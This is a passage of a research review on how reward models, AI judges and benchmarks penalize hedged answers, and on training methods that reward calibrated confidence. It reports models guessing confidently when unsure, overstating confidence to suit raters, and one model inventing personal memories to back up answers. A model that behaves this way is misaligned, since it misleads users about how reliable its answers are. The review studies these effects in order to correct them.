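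A judge that treated a hedge as evidence against an answer could reasonably lose some accuracy. At the rates Sadi and colleagues found, a judge less than 72% sure that an answer is right should switch to the other answer if only the first is hedged. This doesn't justify the leaderboard leader's scores in math. In a separate test on math problems, it scored the right answer above a wrong one 75% of the time, but it scored the unhedged version of a wrong answer above the hedged version more than 99% of the time. The one clear exception to this pattern was the Allen Institute's model, which scored the hedged wrong answer higher 63% of the time on PlausibleQA, a set of questions with plausible wrong answers.

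### Removing the penalty from a reward model

Fein and colleagues also found a way to remove most of the penalty without retraining. A reward model converts a question and answer into a long list of numbers, its internal activity, which can be treated as a vector **h**. The last step computes the score as a weighted sum of those numbers. The correction has three steps:

1. Record **h** for several hundred answers with the hedge and for the same answers without it.
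2. Subtract the average of the unhedged vectors from the average of the hedged ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction **p** that represents hedging.
3. Whenever the model scores a new answer, remove the part of **h** that lies along **p**:

**h**′ = **h** − (**p** · **h**) **p**

Because the score is a weighted sum, moving an answer along **p** no longer changes the score. The average score gap between hedged and unhedged versions of the answers used to find **p** becomes zero, but the effect of hedging still varies from one answer to another.

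That variation was useful because the corrected scores favored directness more when the model could identify the right answer. Fein and colleagues split the questions by whether each reward model could pick the right answer when no answer was hedged. Where it could, the corrected model still scored the direct version of the right answer above the hedged one in most cases, for every model and subject. Where it couldn't, the corrected model scored the hedged version higher in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and subject.

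The correction also introduced a new error by making the four newer models score needlessly hedged right answers above direct ones much more often. On questions they could answer, these models scored the direct right answer higher at least 85% of the time before the correction, but only 55% to 77% of the time afterward.

Accuracy on RewardBench 2, which tests general skill at picking better answers, averaged 70.1% both before and after the correction. In 257 cases where the correction led a model to prefer a different answer, GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred answer as more uncertain on average than the previous one (3.29 versus 2.40 out of 10).

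Accuracy does not capture changes in the size of the scores, however. For one Skywork model, the average score gap between better and worse answers shrank from 20.2 points to 5.2. If a developer kept the same penalty on drift from the starting model, training would then have a weaker effect on every quality, not just on hedging. Fein and colleagues tested how the hedging correction affects reward models' rankings of answers, but did not train a language model with it.

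A similar correction for the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence worked less consistently. For one Skywork model, it raised the correlation between the highest-scoring label and whether the answer was right from 0.18 to 0.39. For the best-calibrated model, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, presumably because that model's response to the labels already reflected knowledge. Removing only half of the direction left that model's correlation unchanged.

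### Language models before and after preference training

If reward models penalize doubt, language models trained on their scores should express less of it. Zhou and colleagues compared three GPT-3 models (a base model, one trained on example answers, and one that had also gone through RLHF) and the base and chat versions of LLaMA-2. The models without RLHF used more hedges than expressions of certainty, while those with RLHF did the reverse. This fits the prediction, but the comparison covers only two families of older models, and the versions within each family may differ in ways other than RLHF.

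Leng and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after answering common-sense questions. Models trained on preferences gave mostly high scores, while the versions without that training gave scores spread more widely across the scale.

Models that sounded surer were not always worse calibrated. Leng and colleagues measured the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right, using two models, six sets of questions and two ways of prompting. After ordinary preference training, the gap shrank in 13 of the 24 comparisons and grew in 11, although they describe this training as making calibration worse. One reason the gap shrank is that training also made the models more accurate. On math word problems that the Llama model solved step by step, its accuracy rose from 55% to 74%, which narrows the gap even for a model that always claims to be sure.

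### AI judges that mark down hedged answers

AI systems now supply some preference data and score many of the tests that developers use to compare models, so hedging can be penalized without any human rater. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five AI judges by adding common hedges to answers without changing their content. In one task, the judge marked a single response to a question right or wrong using a reference answer. In the other, it picked the right answer from two without a reference.

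| AI judge | Marked a right answer as right: plain | Same answer, hedged | Picked the right answer of two: both plain | Only the right one hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95% | 48% | 77% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 95% | 92% | 89% | 72% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 83% | 77% | 77% | 58% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 87% | 89% | 93% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 74% | 93% | 88% |

GPT-4o marked about a fifth of the correct answers wrong when they were hedged but not when they were unhedged, even though it could see the reference answer. It also caught more of the wrong answers when they were hedged (89%, up from 82%), so hedging seems to have made it more likely to mark any answer wrong. Larger judges were generally less affected, but all five judges are well behind current models, so the figures may not hold for judges in use today.

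Human judges behaved differently on the first task. Nine people, in groups of three, each marked 100 answers with the reference in view. Their accuracy was 87.3% for plain answers and 87.0% for hedged ones. As expected from the advisor experiments, the penalty disappeared when people could see the correct answer. The study did not test people without a reference answer, though raters often work that way, so it doesn't show that raters in general are free of the bias.

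The two tasks also test the prediction that side-by-side comparison favors confidence more than separate scoring does. For three of the five judges, hedging the right answer did more damage when they chose between two answers. For the other two, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, it did more damage when they scored a single response. This is a weak test because the judges had a reference answer only when they scored a single response, so the tasks differed in more than format.

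The researchers also had Llama 3 70B choose between answers from GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. Llama chose GPT-4o's answers 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers and changed nothing else, Llama chose them 22.8% of the time.

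## Training and grading rules that reward calibrated answers

Tests may do more than human raters to make models sound too sure. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame the tests that developers use to compare models and often train them to do well on. Most of these tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that declines to answer, even if no human prefers a confident tone.

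### Why guessing pays on a test

Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Guessing is the right strategy on a test that doesn't penalize wrong answers, because a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point and "I don't know" has none. Whatever the test-taker believes, some answer always has a better chance of earning the point than declining.

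The researchers checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, a language model scores answers against a rubric that might rank "I don't know" below an answer containing made-up facts. Letting a model search the web doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because these scoring rules still reward guessing whenever the search fails.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) proposes deducting points for wrong answers and stating the deduction in the question, as some national exams do. It recommends that developers change the established tests instead of adding new ones, because a single test that rewards honesty would have little effect if dozens of others still rewarded guessing.

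### Telling the two causes apart

Tests and raters should affect hedging differently. A test that looks only at the final answer gives "1869" and "I'm not sure, but I think 1869" the same mark, so it encourages a model to guess but not to drop the hedge. Raters who follow the confidence heuristic would also mark down the hedge. A model shaped only by tests should therefore rarely abstain but might still hedge, while one shaped by raters should lose its hedges even on right answers. Some AI judges mark hedged right answers wrong, which makes the two effects harder to tell apart.

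Some evidence shows that grading can make calibration worse even without raters. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On kinds of question it had not trained on, its calibration error (the gap between stated confidence and accuracy) rose from 0.40 to 0.46, and in a second experiment it rose from 0.45 to 0.49. But the model was already overconfident before this training, so neither raters nor tests can explain all of the problem.

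The best evidence that human raters discourage hedging is that reward models score the same answer lower when it contains a hedge, a penalty they can't learn from tests of final answers. The finding that models with RLHF hedge less than those without it is weaker evidence, since developers may also have tuned the RLHF models to do well on tests. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which RLHF reduced some false statements, such as conspiracy theories, so training on ratings doesn't make models less truthful in every way.

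A cleaner experiment would start with copies of one model and train some only on raters' choices and others only on right-or-wrong grades. If both explanations are correct, the first group should stop hedging and the second should stop abstaining. In that case, penalizing wrong answers on tests would reduce guessing, but training on raters' choices would still penalize hedging.

### When a guess is worth making

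Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, built a penalty for wrong answers into training itself. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, gives a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. If the model has a chance p of being right, answering earns on average

p − λ(1 − p)

This is more than zero, the reward for declining, when

p > λ / (1 + λ)

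| Penalty for a wrong answer (λ) | Answer only if more than this sure | Average reward for answering when 90% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.9 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.8 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.6 |
| 100 | 99% | −9.1 |

Kalai and colleagues propose the same rule in reverse. They first choose a confidence threshold, t, then set the penalty for a wrong answer at t/(1 − t). A threshold of 75% requires a penalty of 3, but their paper gives 2, which would lower the threshold to 67%.

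Stating the penalty was not enough to change how existing models behaved. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models, including the now outdated Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they would lose up to 100 points for each wrong answer. The models typically declined fewer than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong, so they would have scored better by declining every question.

Training worked better. The researchers trained a small model on logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. Without a penalty, it got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never declined. With a penalty of 1, it declined about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones, and its errors fell to about 2%. With a penalty of 10, it declined 97% of the easy puzzles early in training but later recovered. With a penalty of 20, it declined everything. A heavy penalty can apparently make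 a model stop attempting questions before it has learned to solve them.

They also trained a larger model on hard problems from a mathematics benchmark. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the other figures.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Points per 100 questions if an error costs 1 | Points per 100 questions if an error costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | Almost none | 77 | −25 |
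| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | About 6% | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 60 | 35 |

The small penalty removed nearly half of the errors and only one right answer in 100, so the model must have had some information about which answers were doubtful. The large penalty removed about three right answers for each error it prevented, which is worthwhile for drug doses but not for homework.

The best penalty depends on the user, but one model could not easily serve everyone. When the researchers trained a single model with the penalty stated in each question, the share of questions it declined to answer varied by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across separately trained models.

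Reinforced Hesitation also leaves out hedged answers. A reader who gets an answer from a model trained with a penalty of 1 can infer that the model was probably more than 50% sure, but not whether it was 55% or 99% sure.

### Scoring stated confidence

To reward a model for saying how sure it is, a developer can use a proper scoring rule, a formula under which a speaker does best on average by stating their true confidence. The best-known is the Brier score, the squared-gap score from the example of the two rain forecasters. A right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If a speaker's real chance of being right is p and they claim q, their average penalty is

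p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The speaker's answer can't change the second term, and the first term is zero only when q equals p. So the forecaster who was 70% sure of rain and said so averaged a penalty of 0.21, while the one who claimed certainty averaged 0.30.

The Brier score alone would be a bad training reward. A model could avoid any penalty by giving an absurd answer and claiming 0% confidence in it. Damani and colleagues therefore added a point for being right. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses

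reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that states its confidence honestly then earns p² on average, so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

This doesn't work with every proper scoring rule. Another common rule penalizes a model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what turned out to be true. Under that rule, with the same extra point, a model less than about 65% sure of its best answer would score higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer and reporting zero confidence in it.

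Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on math problems in one experiment. In the other, they used questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which the researchers had removed. They compared the RLCR-trained model with the original model and with one trained with rewards only for right answers.

| Training and test questions | Measure | Original model | Rewarded for right answers only | RLCR |
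|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on paragraph questions | Accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| | Calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Trained on paragraph questions, tested on other kinds | Accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| | Calibration error | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Trained and tested on math | Accuracy | 56.1% | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| | Calibration error | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Trained on math, tested on other kinds | Accuracy | 47.8% | 52.5% | 50.9% |
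| | Calibration error | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.25 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. But on new kinds of questions, the model's stated confidence was still off by more than 20 percentage points on average. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers.

Even when the calibration error is small, readers may not be able to tell which answers to check. On the paragraph questions, the error was only 0.03, but a randomly chosen right answer had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 69% of the time, where chance is 50%. The model did much better on the frequency test of calibration than on the test used in the advice studies, which measures whether a speaker is more confident when right than when wrong.

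Changing the reward improved calibration more than changing the instructions. When the researchers asked the model rewarded only for right answers to reason about its uncertainty, its calibration error on the paragraph questions barely fell, from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 even without that reasoning.

Mohamadi and colleagues compared their method, Reinforced Hesitation, with an RLCR-style model that declined to answer based on its own stated confidence. The two did equally well when errors carried no penalty, and Reinforced Hesitation did better when they did. A developer who only needs a model to decline at the right times may be better off training for that directly, while RLCR gives readers a confidence number they can weigh for themselves.

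### Training a speaker with a listener in mind

Both methods score the model's answer without accounting for how a reader will interpret it. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) includes the reader by training a "speaker" model against a simulated "listener". Of the training methods here, it is closest to the advice experiments, because the listener relies on how sure the speaker sounds while the trainer knows the correct answer.

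1. The speaker answers each trivia question ten times, expressing its confidence in its own words.
2. A second language model plays the listener and decides whether to accept each answer. The researchers tell it to ignore what it knows and blank out the answer itself, so it has to go by the wording.
3. The researchers check each answer and rank the outcomes. Right answers that the listener accepts and wrong answers that it rejects are equally good. A right answer that it rejects is worse, and a wrong answer that it accepts is worst.
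4. They train the speaker on pairs of answers to the same question, one with a better outcome than the other.

The ranking makes a confident error the worst result, as accuracy feedback did for the advisors in the weight-guessing experiments. But a model scores the same for a right answer that the listener accepts as for a wrong answer that the listener rejects, so the ranking by itself rewards honest wording more than knowledge.

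Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then tested the method on five workers, who accepted or rejected what they believed were a teammate's answers to 100 trivia questions. The researchers left out questions whose answers the workers knew.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 of 37 | 30 of 37 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 of 42 | 17 of 41 |
| Right decisions overall | 52% | 69% |

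Training cut the number of wrong answers people accepted by almost half and barely changed how many right answers they accepted. In the puzzle games with GPT-4.1, by contrast, the AI's hedges made people reject many right moves. Some of the improvement from training may have come from the model declining to answer rather than hedging. On a larger set of trivia questions, the trained model gave no answer about a quarter of the time, although its training examples contained no abstentions. People can hardly accept "I don't know" as an answer, so the test may overstate how well they responded to doubtful wording. The test was also small and used only one of the three trained models.

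The method also changed how the model sounded when it was right. Before training, it had supported answers with invented memories, such as having read about Pearl Harbor in school. Afterward, it sometimes treated questions as obvious, and explained one correct answer about Pearl Harbor with "Duh." The researchers warn that users may find this annoying.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rewrites a model's answers without changing the model. The system estimates how confident an answer sounds, corrects that estimate using a record of right and wrong answers, and looks up phrases that express the corrected confidence. Another model then rewrites the answer with those phrases. Because readers disagree about what words like "probably" mean, the system represents each phrase as a spread of probabilities. The method reduced calibration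 error by up to 58% on the kinds of question used to tune it. However, language models judged how confident each phrase sounded, so the results depend on people reading the phrases as the models do.

### How often leading models guess

Leading models now differ widely in how often they guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Its main score adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for a refusal, which is the reward in Reinforced Hesitation with λ = 1. When the test launched in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

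In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released a harder version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model answered wrongly, answered in part or declined to answer. The rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The company's October article on Gemini 4 Carbon gave a rate of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November, the company reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

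These rates don't show how much a model knows. The company's published scores let readers estimate how often three of the models were right and wrong, and how they would rank if errors carried a larger penalty.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 50% | 48 | 13 |
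| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | About 70% | 46 | 2 |

A test that counted only right answers would reverse this ranking. Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most right answers but also guessed the most, so the best model for a user depends on how easily they can catch errors.

A developer can reduce a model's guessing without reducing its knowledge. On an older set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a guessing rate of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for the later GPT-6 Astra, which also answered slightly more questions correctly. The 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra can't be compared with these figures because it comes from a newer set, which leaves out questions that had become too easy.

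Part of the change that Kalai and colleagues wanted has happened. Artificial Analysis bases 10% of its main index on accuracy in this test and 5% on avoiding wrong answers, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. At those weights, a model with Gemini 4 Carbon's results would gain from an extra guess only if it was at least about 58% sure. But another 10% of the index comes from HLE-Diamond, a set of reasoning and knowledge questions marked right or wrong, so the same model should always guess there.

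### What developers' written rules ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish guidelines that ask their models to express uncertainty honestly. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from 2024, ranked a confident right answer best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It suggested phrases such as "I think" and "I'm not sure" for doubtful answers. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty when it is relevant and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has.

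The OpenAI ranking matches the order that Fein and colleagues proposed for reward models, but when a model should hedge depends on how many points each outcome earns, not just on the order. If the five outcomes, from best to worst, were worth 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 points, a model would do best to answer flatly when it was more than 50% sure and decline when it was less than 50% sure. Hedging would never be the best choice.

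Suppose a confident right answer earns 1 point, a hedged right answer 0.5, no answer 0, a hedged wrong answer −0.5 and a confident wrong answer −3. If the model's chance of being right is p, a confident answer earns 4p − 3 on average and a hedged one p − 0.5. The model should therefore decline when it is less than 50% sure, hedge between 50% and 83%, and answer confidently above that. To make hedging worthwhile, a developer has to penalize a confident error much more than a hedged one, not just half a point more.

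Written rules also have to reach the model through training, and raters who don't know the right answer can't apply OpenAI's ranking.

### When raters still choose the final answer

A developer might train a model to state calibrated confidence and then use people's ratings to improve everything else about its answers. If the raters never learn which answers are correct, their ratings could undo some of the calibration.

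Suppose a model's reward includes the Brier penalty, and raters' preference for confidence adds b points for each unit of stated confidence q. The model then does best by maximizing

bq − (q − p)²

which gives q = p + b/2, up to a limit of 100%. If b is 0.2, a model that is 70% sure will claim 80%. If b is 0.6, it will claim 100%, and so will a model that is 95% sure. A modest preference for confidence would therefore make every number too high by about the same amount, and a reader who knew this could correct for it. A stronger one would erase the difference between fairly sure and nearly certain.

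The result could be worse if the developer trained on the two rewards one after the other. The second stage would have no penalty for exaggeration, so only the limit on drift from the earlier model would keep the numbers calibrated. If that limit is weak, training can turn a 60–40 preference among raters into a pattern in nearly all of the model's answers, as the earlier arithmetic showed.

Choosing between answers can make the stated confidence inaccurate even if no model exaggerates. Suppose two perfectly calibrated models give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one with 90% confidence and the other with 60%. If their evidence is independent, the more confident answer has about an 86% chance of being right. Raters are sensible to pick it, but its stated confidence of 90% is slightly too high.

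Developers could reduce these problems by showing raters the right answer where there is one, since human judges with a reference answer were no less accurate when answers were hedged. They could also ask raters to compare answers with the expressions of confidence removed, then add them back afterward. Yeh and colleagues' rewriting method would allow this because it works on finished answers. But companies also care whether users like the product, and people in the experiment on refusals were more satisfied with wrong answers than with "I'm unable to answer that question".

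A direct test would take a model trained with RLCR, train it further on ordinary preference data, and measure its calibration error before and after. Leng and colleagues found that preference training reduced calibration error about as often as it increased it. This doesn't answer the question, because their models had not been trained to state calibrated confidence and so had little calibration that preference training could reduce.
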